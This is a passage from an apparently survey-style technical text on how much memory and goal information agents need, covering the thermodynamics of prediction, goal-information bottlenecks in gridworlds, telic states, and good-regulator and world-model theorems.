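### Remembering only the world one visits

Baltieri and colleagues also define an environment model that covers only the actions the agent might take. If a query involves any other action, the model returns a failure symbol and enters a failure state permanently. In the example, this restricted model has six states, which are the five in the table and the failure state.

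They prove that, apart from the failure state, the states of such a model are always groupings of the joint model's states. If two histories have the same joint future, the actions the agent might take are the same after both, and each leads to the same observations with the same probabilities. One state of the restricted model can therefore represent both histories. The states of the full environment model aren't guaranteed to be groupings of the joint model's states, because the joint process contains no information about actions the agent never takes.

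An agent with limited memory may therefore mirror only the part of the world that its own behaviour takes it to. How much it has to mirror depends on what it uses the memory for. Following the controller's rule takes three states, and predicting what will happen while following it takes five. Comparing the rule with alternatives, such as holding for ten steps, requires the full environment model, which a memory limit alone gives the agent no reason to keep.

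This also makes a compact memory fragile. If the controller started holding three times in a row, the restricted model would return only its failure symbol at the third hold, even though the environment had not changed. Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact representation learned from experience may describe a particular pairing of agent and environment rather than the environment alone. The same ambiguity arises when interpreting belief states in transformer networks.

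The contrast between five states and infinitely many depends on requiring perfect prediction. The example has no reward, but we can add a task in which the agent must guess the hidden bit after a reset. It is right 90% of the time after one observation, 97% after three and 99% after five. Most of the infinitely many beliefs therefore add almost nothing to its performance, so an agent with a small memory could drop them and lose little, as the cell colony could with fine distinctions between its sizes.

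### The energy cost of useless memory

A memory that predicts nothing can also waste energy. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, study a physical system, such as a molecule, that responds to a changing signal. The system's state M retains some information about the current signal X, and part of this is also information about the next signal, X′. They prove that the average work dissipated while the signal changes is

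kT ln 2 × [I(M;X) − I(M;X′)]

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and kT ln 2 is the minimum heat released by erasing one bit.

In the derivation, the system's state stays fixed while the signal changes, so the work done on the system equals the change in its average energy. Only free energy is available to do work afterwards, and it falls as uncertainty about the system's state increases. That uncertainty is H(M|X) before the change and H(M|X′) after it. The difference equals the information in brackets, which Still and colleagues call nostalgia.

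A system that copies the state of the lamp holds 0.92 bits about its present state and 0.25 bits about its next one, so it dissipates two thirds of a bit at each step. This copy is also the lamp's smallest perfect predictor, so a minimal memory can still be wasteful. A less accurate copy would waste less but also predict less, and the waste disappears only if the system remembers nothing. Still and colleagues therefore recommend maximising predictive power for a given amount of memory, which is again an information bottleneck.

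At body or room temperature, the energy corresponding to two thirds of a bit is only about 2% of what a cell gets from one molecule of its fuel, ATP. That may matter for a molecular motor, which uses ATP one molecule at a time, but hardly for a nerve cell.

Nostalgia is also only part of the total dissipation, because the system loses more energy as it relaxes after each change. According to *Energy dissipation and information flow in coupled Markovian systems* (2018), nostalgia accounts for most of the total when the system relaxes quickly and the signal drives it strongly, and its share is smallest when the driving is weak. *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (2019) finds that devices that generate a pattern similarly lose work when they discard information about the past that never shows up in the pattern's future.

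Good prediction can take extra energy. *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013) compares sensors that follow a signal that rises and falls regularly. A sensor that tracks the signal perfectly registers its present level but not whether it is rising or falling. A slower sensor lags behind the signal, so it retains some of the past and can resolve this ambiguity. The slower sensor predicts better over a range of forecasting intervals, but it dissipates energy to do so. Efficiency therefore favours memory that is predictive for its size, which is not necessarily the memory that predicts best.

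### When actions affect what the agent sees

Still and colleagues assume that the system does not influence the signal, an assumption that fails in a perception-action loop. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *The Work Capacity of Channels with Memory*, drop it. Their agent repeatedly turns a sensor reading S into an action A while updating its memory M. By the second law of thermodynamics, the work it can extract is at most the increase in entropy this causes. Averaged over many rounds, the entropy of the memory itself cancels, leaving

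work per round = H(A|M) − H(S|M)

in units of kT ln 2. The agent gains by receiving readings it can predict and producing actions that its own memory does not reveal.

If actions have no effect on later readings, these two aims never conflict. The best agent predicts its readings as well as possible, chooses its actions uniformly at random and keeps no record of them. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025), a later version of the paper, proves that this also holds for an agent with any fixed number of memory states.

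The aims do conflict in a simple world with two actions. Action 0 always produces reading 0, while action 1 produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. To predict the next reading as well as possible, the agent has to remember which action it just took, but a remembered action contributes no entropy because the agent's memory already determines it.

| Agent | H(A\|M) | H(S\|M) | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
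| chooses evenly, forgets its action | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| chooses 0 in 71% of rounds, forgets its action | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| chooses 0 in 71% of rounds, remembers its action | 0 | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| always chooses 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second agent reaches the maximum for this world. It chooses action 0 more often than action 1 because this makes its readings more predictable, and that gain outweighs the loss of randomness in its actions. The last agent predicts perfectly but extracts nothing, and no other maximally predictive agent can extract more. Fiderer and colleagues conclude that neither maximal prediction nor the old rule for actions, which was to randomise them fully and forget them, remains optimal in general. In this world the best agent still forgets its actions but doesn't choose them with equal probability.

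These agents' only goal is to extract work, and the researchers leave agents with other goals to future studies. An animal may need good predictions to find food, however much free energy they require. But the result removes one general argument for expecting living things to have predictive memories, because an agent whose actions affect what it senses can sometimes save energy by predicting less well than it could.

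## What an agent must keep about its goals

An agent with a single goal can have that goal built into its habits, as the blind agents that drifted towards a corner of the grid did. An agent that pursues different goals at different times also has to remember which one it is pursuing. In Van Dijk's example, somebody entering a kitchen cannot tell from the room alone whether to make tea or a sandwich.

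Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, model this by giving the agent a goal G at the start, which stays fixed until the agent reaches it or gives it up. The world works the same way for every goal, and only the rewards differ. The policy π(a|s,g) gives the probability of each action for each combination of state and goal. Relevant goal information is the least information about its goal that the agent must bring to its choice of action:

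minimise I(G;A|S) subject to average value ≥ required value

The measure is conditional on the state because goal and location are often informative only together. The solution has the familiar exponential form,

π(a|s,g) = p(a|s) e^(βQ(s,g,a)) / Z(s,g)

where Q(s,g,a) is the value of action a in state s for an agent with goal g. The habit p(a|s) is what the agent does in state s on average over all its goals. In the earlier calculations, an agent had one habit for the whole world and paid for departing from it. Here it can have a different habit in every state at no cost, because only information about the goal counts. *InfoBot* (2019) applies this penalty to trained networks, which follow a default behaviour unless using the goal is worthwhile.

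### Two doors

Suppose a corridor leads to a junction with two doors, and behind each door are two possible goals, one on the left and one on the right. All four goals are equally likely, so identifying the goal takes 2 bits.

| Place | Choice | Goal information needed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | walk on | 0 |
| junction | left or right door | 1 |
| behind the door | left or right | 1 |

In the corridor, the same action is right for all four goals. At the junction, the agent needs to know only which door its goal is behind. Once through, it can forget which door it took and needs only the goal's position in the room. It uses both bits of information about its goal during the trip, but never at the same time.

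Van Dijk calculated the same quantity for a much larger world of several connected rooms, in which any free cell could be the goal. Identifying a cell takes 9.4 bits, but an agent that always took a shortest route needed only 1.06 bits of information about its goal per step. It could never need more than 2 bits per step, because it had only four possible moves.

These figures describe what the agent needs for its current choice. Van Dijk pictures a small working memory that the agent reloads from a permanent store, which must still contain the whole goal. Limiting the channel from goal to action therefore does not shrink the store.

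An agent needs less information about its goal if it can perform less than optimally. In a six-room grid, van Dijk and colleagues found that an agent could achieve close to 90% of the maximum value with half the goal information that optimal behaviour requires. Agents needed the most goal information in the middle of the grid, where the goal could be in any direction. They needed less near the outer walls, where the goal usually lay in one direction, and in doorways, where only two moves were useful.

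### Rituals and open options

Suppose an agent in an open field has two equally likely goals, one due north and one to the north-east. Going north is a good first step towards either. As with ties between states, the first step uses some information about the goal if the agent chooses at random between equally good moves, and none if it goes north for both goals.

An agent with little goal information therefore behaves as similarly as possible for different goals, which van Dijk calls ritualised behaviour. He compared two optimal policies in the large world, one that minimised goal information and one that chose evenly among the best moves. Both reached the goal equally quickly, but the policy that minimised goal information used certain paths much more often, and these formed a lattice of cells in line with the doorways.

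Van Dijk expects the effect in other tasks because the minimisation brings the policy for each goal closer to the average over goals. That argument applies generally, but the lattice was found in one gridworld. Rituals also arise only when several actions are equally good. At the two doors, each goal has only one shortest route, so all optimal agents behave identically, however little information they use.

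Van Dijk and colleagues also interpret such behaviour as least commitment, a planning strategy that postpones choices for as long as possible. If the goal in the field changes from north-east to north after the first step, an agent that went north has lost nothing, while one that went east has to go back. Delaying can be harmful, as when a driver turns into a corner at the last moment, but the model includes such risks in the reward.

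Minimising goal information tends to produce least-commitment policies but does not guarantee them. In the forager's example where one of the four signs accepted either turn, suppose the signs stand for goals. Two of the other three goals require turning left, so always turning left for the goal that accepts either turn would keep the most goals open. The policy that minimises goal information turns left for that goal only two times in three.

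### Exchanging knowledge of the goal for knowledge of the world

If knowing the goal and knowing one's location have different costs, an agent might save on the more expensive kind. Van Dijk and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the two for a required level of performance:

α I(S;A|G) + (1 − α) I(G;A|S)

The weight α is high when information about the state is heavily penalised. Van Dijk solved this problem for a six-room grid at many weights and performance levels. Below the optimum, an agent could reach the same performance with less goal information and more state information, or the reverse. He reports that the relative weighting made no difference for optimal behaviour.

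That last result does not hold for every task. Suppose a traveller arrives at one of two stations and wants to go to either the beach or the museum, with all four combinations equally likely. At both stations, the beach is to the left. At the south station, the museum is to the right. At the north station, the traveller can reach the museum equally fast by going left or right.

| Way to the museum from the north station | Goal information (bits) | Location information (bits) |
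|---|---|---|
| right | 1 | 0 |
| left | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A traveller who always goes right for the museum does not need to know which station this is. One who always goes left from the north station can ignore the goal there, but has to recognise the station when going to the museum. Both policies are optimal. When several actions are equally good, knowledge of the goal and knowledge of the world can therefore partly replace each other without any loss of performance, so the informational limits alone do not determine how much of each an agent has.

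### Sub-goals

Two cells can require equally much goal information while differing in how much of it is new. Van Dijk measures the new part as

I(G;Aₜ | earlier states and actions, current state)

which is what the current action requires beyond what earlier decisions already used. In the two-door example it is zero in the corridor, 1 bit at the junction and 1 bit behind the door.

Van Dijk and colleagues estimated this quantity in their six-room grid from sequences of up to five steps, taking only the earlier actions into account. It was highest at doorways and corners. They propose that an agent reaches a sub-goal when new information about its goal starts to guide its actions. Designers of learning systems often find sub-goals by looking for bottlenecks in a map of the possible moves, and *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* develops the information-based definition as an alternative.

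In his thesis, van Dijk added a measure of old goal information, meaning what earlier decisions reveal about the goal beyond what the current action reveals. In another six-room grid, both old and new goal information were high at doorways, where the agent no longer needed to know which exit to take and started to need the goal's position in the next room. Only new goal information was high at cells where the lines between different doorways cross, because the agent was adding to what it knew but could drop little of it.

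Old information is not always safe to forget, because the measure depends only on the past. Suppose a traveller turns left or right depending on the goal, reaches the same bridge either way, and has to make the same turn again after crossing it. On the bridge, the traveller has 1 bit of old information by this measure, but will still need it at the next turn.

*IR-VIC* (2019) extends the idea to learning agents that develop their own options, which are internal goals for reaching different final states. Training reduces how much information about the option each action uses, and the few states where this amount remains high serve as sub-goals. Like the gridworld results, this is evidence that the definition is useful for finding structure, but nobody has proved that such states coincide with doorways or bottlenecks in general.

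### Squeezing the goal memory

So far, the agent's permanent store could contain the full goal. Van Dijk also limited the store itself by replacing the goal with a summary G̃ that can take only a few values. The summary must help predict the actions of an optimal agent in each state:

minimise I(G;G̃) subject to I(G̃;A|S) ≥ required amount

This is an information bottleneck. When the summary could take three to six values in a six-room grid, each goal belonged to exactly one group, and neighbouring goals usually shared a group. The boundaries between groups tended to run through doorways, and they matched the rooms especially well when there were six groups.

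The two doors help explain why rooms are useful categories. With a one-bit summary, the agent can record either the door or the position behind it, and either one determines one of its two choices. If the corridor had a second fork where the correct turn also depended on the door, recording the door would determine two of the three choices. In a building with many rooms, most trips lead to another room, so more decisions depend on the goal's room than on its exact position.

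To find the best number of groups, van Dijk divided the goal information in the summary by the most information its values could carry. In grids with four, six and nine rooms, this ratio peaked at one group per room. In an asymmetric six-room grid, it peaked at seven groups, which split the largest room in two.

These peaks are weaker evidence for natural categories than they seem. When each goal belongs to exactly one group, the ratio measures only how equal in size the groups are. Three groups containing a half, a quarter and a quarter of the goals score 0.95, and three equal groups score 1, whatever their shape. One group per room therefore scores well when the rooms are the same size. The plotted scores also differed by at most 0.03. The match between the groups and the walls is more interesting, because the ratio does not produce it.

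*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) measures what any goal summary Z leaves out as I(A;G|S,Z), the goal information that the action still requires when the state and the summary are known. If V is the value of the current state for the current goal, this equals

I(A;G|S,V) − I(A;Z|S,V) + I(A;V|S,Z)

Suppose the four goals behind the two doors are equally far from the junction, so V is the same for all of them. A summary that records only V omits the full bit the agent needs at the junction (the three terms are 1, 0 and 0), while one that records which door the goal is behind omits none of it (the terms are 1, 1 and 0). A representation can therefore encode exactly how good a situation is for the goal without encoding what to do.

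Van Dijk then required the summary G̃ to make the agent's location as informative as possible about the next action, so the constraint became a minimum on I(S;A|G̃). For example, someone on a staircase can use the current floor to choose between going up and down only by comparing it with their destination.

In a nine-room grid, the resulting groups extended through the walls into neighbouring rooms. They divided the world into regions around its centre, and when there were enough groups, small ones marked the centre. Van Dijk interprets them as a global frame of reference that records the goal's general direction and leaves out local obstacles. He reports similar patterns in other layouts, but does not prove that a limit on goal memory always produces such a pattern.

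This frame also depends on how the agent can move. The agent could move north, east, south and west, so knowing that the goal was in the north-east made it useful for the agent to know its own location. Van Dijk expects different actions to produce a different frame, and a useful frame to be hard to find if the same action had unrelated effects in different places. Like the distances that include the effort of deciding, the frame depends on both the agent and its world.

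### States that come from goals

In all these models, the researcher supplies the states and asks what the agent must know about its goal. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023) instead starts from a stream of observations and actions and lets the goal determine which experiences count as the same state. It doesn't assume an underlying set of states or a reward function.

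*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) defines a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. If an agent is indifferent between two distributions, they belong to the same telic state, from the Greek *telos*, meaning end or purpose. In the paper's example, six routes lead to a park. For somebody who only wants to get there, all six form one telic state. If the walker also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café form one state and the rest another. The paper traces the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people class different objects together because they serve the same purpose.

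Telic states and relevant goal information both discard distinctions that don't matter to a purpose, but they apply to different things. The forager at the fork gets food by turning left at a red sign or right at a blue one. If it cares only about food, both experiences belong to the same telic state, but it must still tell red from blue to choose a turn. *States as goal-directed concepts* acknowledges that the approach takes the available actions and observations as given, which moves part of the problem from state representations to sensory and motor ones.

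This also limits a prediction by Amir and colleagues. They expect agents with telic states to learn faster when a reward requires visiting several places in order and within time limits, because telic states group all successful routes together. This grouping identifies which routes count as successes, but an agent halfway through one still has to remember how far it has got and how much time has passed.

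Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, add an informational limit. An agent starts with a default policy and can change it in steps, each of which may move the policy by at most δ, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A set of telic states is telic-controllable if the agent can reach every one of them in a finite number of such steps. When a state is out of reach, their algorithm inserts an intermediate one:

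1. Find the distribution in the unreachable state that is closest to what the default policy produces.
2. Mix the two distributions until the mixture is exactly δ away from the default.
3. Make the mixture and everything the agent cannot distinguish from it a new telic state, ranked between the other two.

The algorithm needs a tolerance ε for deciding what the agent can distinguish, since real probabilities are almost never exactly equal. But with a tolerance, experiences no longer fall into separate classes. If ε is 10 percentage points, a success rate of 50% counts as the same as 58%, and 58% as the same as 66%, but 50% and 66% count as different. Amir and colleagues avoid this problem in their example by using fixed thresholds.

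In the example, an agent takes 30 random steps along a line, starting at 0. It wants to finish between 1 and 3 and avoid finishing between −3 and −1. By default, its steps have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Policies that make finishing in the desired region at least 10 percentage points more likely than finishing in the undesired one form one telic state. Policies that do the reverse form a second, and the rest form a third.

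Amir and colleagues report that, with a limit of 1 bit per step, the agent could reach every telic state. When they moved the centre of the desired region from 2 to 2.5, the agent could no longer reach the corresponding state. Their algorithm added an intermediate state whose policy had a mean step of 1.37, and from there the agent could reach the desired state.

These numbers do not follow from the formulas given for the task. A policy with a mean step of 0.083 and a standard deviation of 0.5 differs from the default by only 0.46 bits per step, yet it favours the shifted region by about 21 percentage points, so the desired state is still within reach. An agent with a mean step of 1.37 would finish around 41, far beyond the desired region. The example illustrates how the algorithm works, but it is not evidence that a small change of goal requires an intermediate state.

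### What behaviour reveals about the goal

An agent's actions reveal the information it uses about its goal, because I(G;A|S) is symmetric in goal and action. An agent that minimises this quantity therefore reveals as little as possible about its goal at each step to an observer who can see its location. Van Dijk and colleagues call this goal-concealing behaviour. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) treats such quantities as upper bounds on what an observer can infer. Actions that carry no goal information reveal nothing about the goal, and an observer with limited computing power may learn less than the bound allows.

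Hiding the goal at each step does not keep it secret over a whole trip. An observer of the two-door agent learns nothing in the corridor, 1 bit at the junction and 1 bit behind the door, and these 2 bits together identify the goal. In general, the new goal information from all the steps adds up to everything an observer can learn about the goal from the agent's states and actions, because the goal affects the trip only through the actions.

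*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) studies this total for a person whose goal an AI assistant cannot see. It defines goal revelation as I(G;ξ|s), where ξ is the sequence of states that follows from the starting state s, and proves a lower bound on it that depends on how reliably the person succeeds. If there are four equally likely goals, no sequence satisfies two of them, and the person achieves each one nine times in ten, then the states must reveal at least 1.37 of the 2 bits. An agent that reliably reaches distinct goals can delay revealing which one it is pursuing, but it cannot hide this from someone who sees the whole sequence.

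An observer can fail to learn the goal for two reasons. Either several goals lead to the same behaviour, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call aliasing, or different behaviours lead to the same visible states, which they call ambiguity. If B is the class of goals that share a behaviour, the remaining uncertainty is

H(G|ξ,s) = H(G|B,s) + H(B|ξ,s)

with aliasing as the first term and ambiguity as the second. If a hundred goals produce only two behaviours, nobody can learn more than 1 bit about the goal from watching, however long they watch. For the two-door agent, an observer who stops watching at the doors cannot tell apart two goals behind the same door.

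Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measured both effects in 50,000 random one-step tasks with five goals and eight actions. Identifying the goal took 2.32 bits, of which behaviour revealed 0.50 on average. Ambiguity from random outcomes hid 1.69 bits, and aliasing, where different goals lead to the same behaviour, hid 0.14. These proportions depend on how the tasks were generated.

How much an agent's results reveal about its goal does not depend on whether it achieves that goal. Suppose a device has two buttons, one for each of two equally likely goals. Each button gives the desired result 90% of the time and otherwise produces the same failure whichever button was pressed, so the results reveal 0.9 bits about the user's goal. If the wiring is swapped so that each button gives the other's result, the results still reveal 0.9 bits, but the user never succeeds. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that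 the number of bits stays the same under any relabelling of equally likely goals, so a match measured only in bits cannot show that behaviour serves the goal it reflects.

### Differences that matter for action

An agent must distinguish between goals only when they require different actions. At the junction, two goals behind the same door are equivalent, even if their descriptions differ. If a third door opened directly onto one of the two, the agent would have to tell them apart at the junction, although neither goal had changed. An agent's permanent store can also merge goals that require the same behaviour throughout, so an agent with a hundred goals but two behaviours needs to store only 1 bit.

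An informational limit therefore favours representing only the differences between goals that affect action, and at each moment only those that affect the next choice. It gives an agent no reason to represent its goals as they are described. The differences that matter depend on the layout of the world and the available actions, so a compact goal memory also reflects part of the environment, such as which places are behind the same door. Theorems on agents that perform well on many goals address the separate question of whether such agents must contain a model of how their environment responds.

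## Whether good performance requires an internal model

An internal model describes how an environment responds to actions, so anyone who has the model can predict the result of an action before taking it. An agent may contain this description in a recognisable form, or an observer may only be able to infer it from the agent's behaviour. Several theorems are attempts to derive a model from good performance alone, mostly without assuming that the agent has limited memory. Their definitions of good performance differ, and their definitions of a model differ even more.

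### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning it has the same structure.

Suppose an automatic vent regulates the temperature in a greenhouse. The weather S and the vent's position R together determine the temperature Z. The vent is successful if it makes the entropy H(Z) as small as possible, and simple if it does not randomise unnecessarily.

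On cloudy days, the vent might sometimes open halfway, which gives 20 degrees, and sometimes stay shut, which gives 22. Overall, 60% of days end at 20 degrees and 40% at 22. If the vent opened halfway more often on cloudy days, so that a tenth of all days moved from 22 degrees to 20, the entropy would fall from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy, so an optimal vent produces only one temperature in each kind of weather. The simplest optimal vent also uses only one position in each kind of weather, even if another would give the same temperature, so its position is a function of the weather.

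The good regulator theorem proves only that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states this result as a homomorphism, which allows one state of the regulator to correspond to many states of the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the function can even be constant. If a room stays at its target of 20 degrees in any weather with the vent shut, a board nailed over the vent is an optimal regulator and, by the theorem's definition, a model of the weather. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), called the title and summary of the theorem's original paper perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics.

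The theorem therefore establishes only a weak match between regulator and system. Each of the regulator's responses corresponds to a group of system states, but all the states may fall into one group. Since the vent acts once and measures the weather perfectly, the theorem has no bearing on whether a regulator can predict anything.

### Two repairs

Wentworth first considers a regulator that sees only a noisy signal of the system's state. If two signals imply the same probabilities for the system's possible states, the same response is optimal for both, so the simplest optimal regulator's response depends only on those probabilities. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the proof to systems with random outcomes.

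Wentworth's main fix adds a limit on memory. The regulator receives its data first, keeps a summary, and only later receives its task. He says this information bottleneck can force the regulator to use a model.

For example, a gardener reads the frost forecast in the morning and writes one symbol on a card. In the afternoon, the gardener learns which plant to look after and must decide whether to cover it using only the card. If covering the plant costs half of what it is worth, the gardener should cover it when the risk of frost is above 50%. If this is the only possible task, two symbols are enough. But if the cost could be any fraction of the plant's worth, then for any two different forecasts, some task requires covering the plant after one and not the other. Using the same symbol for both would sometimes lead to the wrong choice, so the gardener needs a separate symbol for every level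 of risk.

Under these conditions, the smallest sufficient memory has exactly one state for each set of probabilities that the data can support. The states match these sets because the later tasks vary and memory is limited, but the symbols used for the states can be arbitrary. The memory represents what state the world is in, but need not contain any rules about how the world changes.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, and they look for a theorem that also covers these. They prove that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses.

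A simple version of the argument pairs each internal state of the agent with the set of environment states from which an agent in that internal state would succeed indefinitely, and treats this set as everything the agent believes possible. If the true environment state is in the current set and the agent takes a step, the new environment state must be in the set for its new internal state, because an agent that will succeed indefinitely will still do so one step later. So if the set contains the true state at the start, it always will, as consistent beliefs should.

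These beliefs can be trivial. A heater that is always on in a polar hut has one internal state, which an observer can interpret as a permanent belief that it is cold outside. The environment an agent appears to believe in may also differ from the real one. The theorem is much more general than Conant and Ashby's because it defines a model as something an observer can attribute to an agent, so it does not establish what the agent contains.

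### The internal model principle

Control theory has a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s. It applies to a controller that senses only its own error and must bring that error to exactly zero despite a lasting disturbance, even if the system's parameters differ slightly from those the controller was designed for. Any such controller must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

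Suppose the greenhouse now has a heater, and a steady wind cools it by 2 degrees an hour. If e is the deviation from the target temperature and u is the heating, then

e(t+1) = 0.8e(t) + u(t) − 2

A controller that heats in proportion to the error, with u = −0.6e, settles at 2.5 degrees below the target. It cannot do better, because without an error it would stop heating. A controller can fix this by also keeping a running total of past errors:

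z(t+1) = z(t) + e(t)
u(t) = −0.6e(t) − 0.2z(t)

The error now falls to zero while the total settles at −10, which keeps the heating at exactly 2 degrees an hour.

This example illustrates the idea behind the proof. Once the error is zero, the controller receives no further information but must keep cancelling the disturbance, so its own dynamics must generate the cancelling signal. With zero error, the running total follows the rule z(t+1) = z(t), the same rule as a steady wind. If the wind rose and fell in a daily cycle, a running total would not be enough, and the controller would need an internal oscillator with a 24-hour period.

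The controller mirrors only the dynamics of the disturbance, like the counter that kept time with the lighthouse beam. This mirroring depends on the controller sensing only its error. A controller that could measure the wind directly could cancel it without memory.

A running total also models very little about the wind. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both the internal model principle and the good regulator theorem define "internal model" so loosely that it covers systems that do not use one. The nailed-up board makes this objection hard to answer for the good regulator theorem. The internal model principle holds up better because it at least specifies which dynamics the controller must reproduce.

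Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, replaces entropy with the length of the shortest program that generates a system's output. A good regulator makes this program shorter by some number of bits, Δ. Given an output x, Ruffini proves that the probability of a particular world W and regulator R is at most

C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

where C is a constant and M(W:R) is the amount of information that the descriptions of W and R share. If Δ is 20 bits and the two share nothing, the bound is about C divided by a million. The better the regulation, the less likely it is that world and regulator have little in common. This is a result about amounts of shared information and about which pairs are probable, so it does not rule out a particular successful regulator that shares nothing with its world.

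### Recovering a model by asking for choices

Richens and colleagues require much more of the agent, so they can derive a much more detailed model. Their environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent can reach every state from every other and has at least two actions, and the transition probabilities never change.

The agent takes a goal as input and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then to the charging station, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is its maximum failure rate relative to an optimal agent.

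From the choices of such an agent, an observer can recover every transition probability approximately. Suppose each push on a sticky door opens it with probability P = 0.7. The observer offers a robot a goal with two alternatives:

- press the green button, then open the door at most r times in ten pushes
- press the red button, then open the door more than r times in ten pushes

The robot has to commit itself with its first action, before it pushes the door at all.

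| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | green |

An optimal robot switches from red to green at r = 7, the median number of openings. Only values of P between about 0.64 and 0.74 give a median of 7, so the observer can estimate P without watching any pushes. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers all the transition probabilities.

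The answer is less precise when the robot is less reliable. Pressing red at r = 7 still has 62% of the best possible chance, and a robot with δ = 0.4 needs only 60%, so it may press red there and switch only at r = 8.

The error bound follows from how far the switch can be from the average. At the switch, both "this many openings or fewer" and "this many or more" must have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality then limits the distance between the switch and the average number of openings. Each push counts as two sub-goals and the first action as one more, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. In terms of depth, the bound is

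|estimate − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

| P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 0.7 | 901 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

An agent with a high failure rate can therefore reveal as much as a reliable one if its goals are long enough. In the last row, the possible error is larger than the transition's probability, so an imperfect agent need not represent that the transition can happen.

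The result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues also consider myopic agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve in the next step. An observer learns nothing about the value of any single transition probability from the behaviour of a myopic agent, even an optimal one. If the agent pushes one door rather than another, the observer learns that the first is more likely to open, but the chances could be 90% and 10% or 20% and 10%.

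They tested the recovery in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, training agents on random experience and giving the more capable agents longer records. At every depth, each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The recovered models still had low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the goal depth the agents could handle. The theorem's assumptions are therefore stricter than the method needs, at least in a small environment.

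Here the agent's internal structure mirrors the environment's dynamics, in the environment's own terms. This model covers the whole environment because the goals require the agent to judge every action in every state. An agent with a fixed routine, however, needs to model only the situations its own behaviour leads to.

Representation theorems in decision theory also derive beliefs from choices, but they do not require the beliefs to be true. According to Richens and colleagues, such a theorem may assign a model of the world even to an agent that acts at random. Their own procedure recovers the environment's real dynamics because they assume that the agent actually succeeds in it. If they assume instead that the agent does well by its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, accurate or not.

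Even a perfect set of transition probabilities leaves out some causal knowledge. If two features of the environment always change together, the probabilities usually do not determine which one influences the other. An agent can pursue any goal in that environment without knowing this, but it would need this knowledge if somebody intervened on one of the features.

### Random choices and hidden states

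*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided δ is below one half. The limit is needed because a robot that tosses a coin to choose a button always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet an observer can learn nothing about the door from its choices. When δ is below one half, the observer looks for the value of r at which the robot becomes more likely to choose green than red. With fifty pushes, P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.11 for agents that may randomise and 0.07 for those that don't.

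Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The observer can offer a choice between just two sequences of results, whereas a goal about ten pushes covers all 1,024. Suppose the robot can aim either to open the door r times in a row or to fail once. With P = 0.7, three openings in a row have a 34% chance and four have a 24% chance, compared with 30% for a single failure. The robot therefore prefers the openings when r = 3 and the failure when r = 4. From these two choices, the observer can infer that P is between 0.68 and 0.72.

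The theorem also holds when the agent cannot see the state of its environment, even if every state looks the same. The goals have no deadline, so after its first action a blind robot can wander at random. It will eventually reach the door and push it the required number of times, though it may never find out that it has succeeded. Its only real decision is the first, which depends only on P.

This part of the extension is therefore weaker than it sounds. The goals refer to the true states, so someone other than the agent has to check whether it achieved them. If the goals referred only to the agent's observations, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing any transition probability. Cifuentes also notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success. Living agents face deadlines and learn about the world through their senses, so it remains open how much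 of the theorem applies to them.

### What an optimal policy for one reward reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, replace the many goals with a single reward. They consider an observer who starts with no idea how the environment works, and calculate how much the observer learns about its transition probabilities from finding out which policy is optimal. The Touchette-Lloyd bound instead concerns information about the current state.

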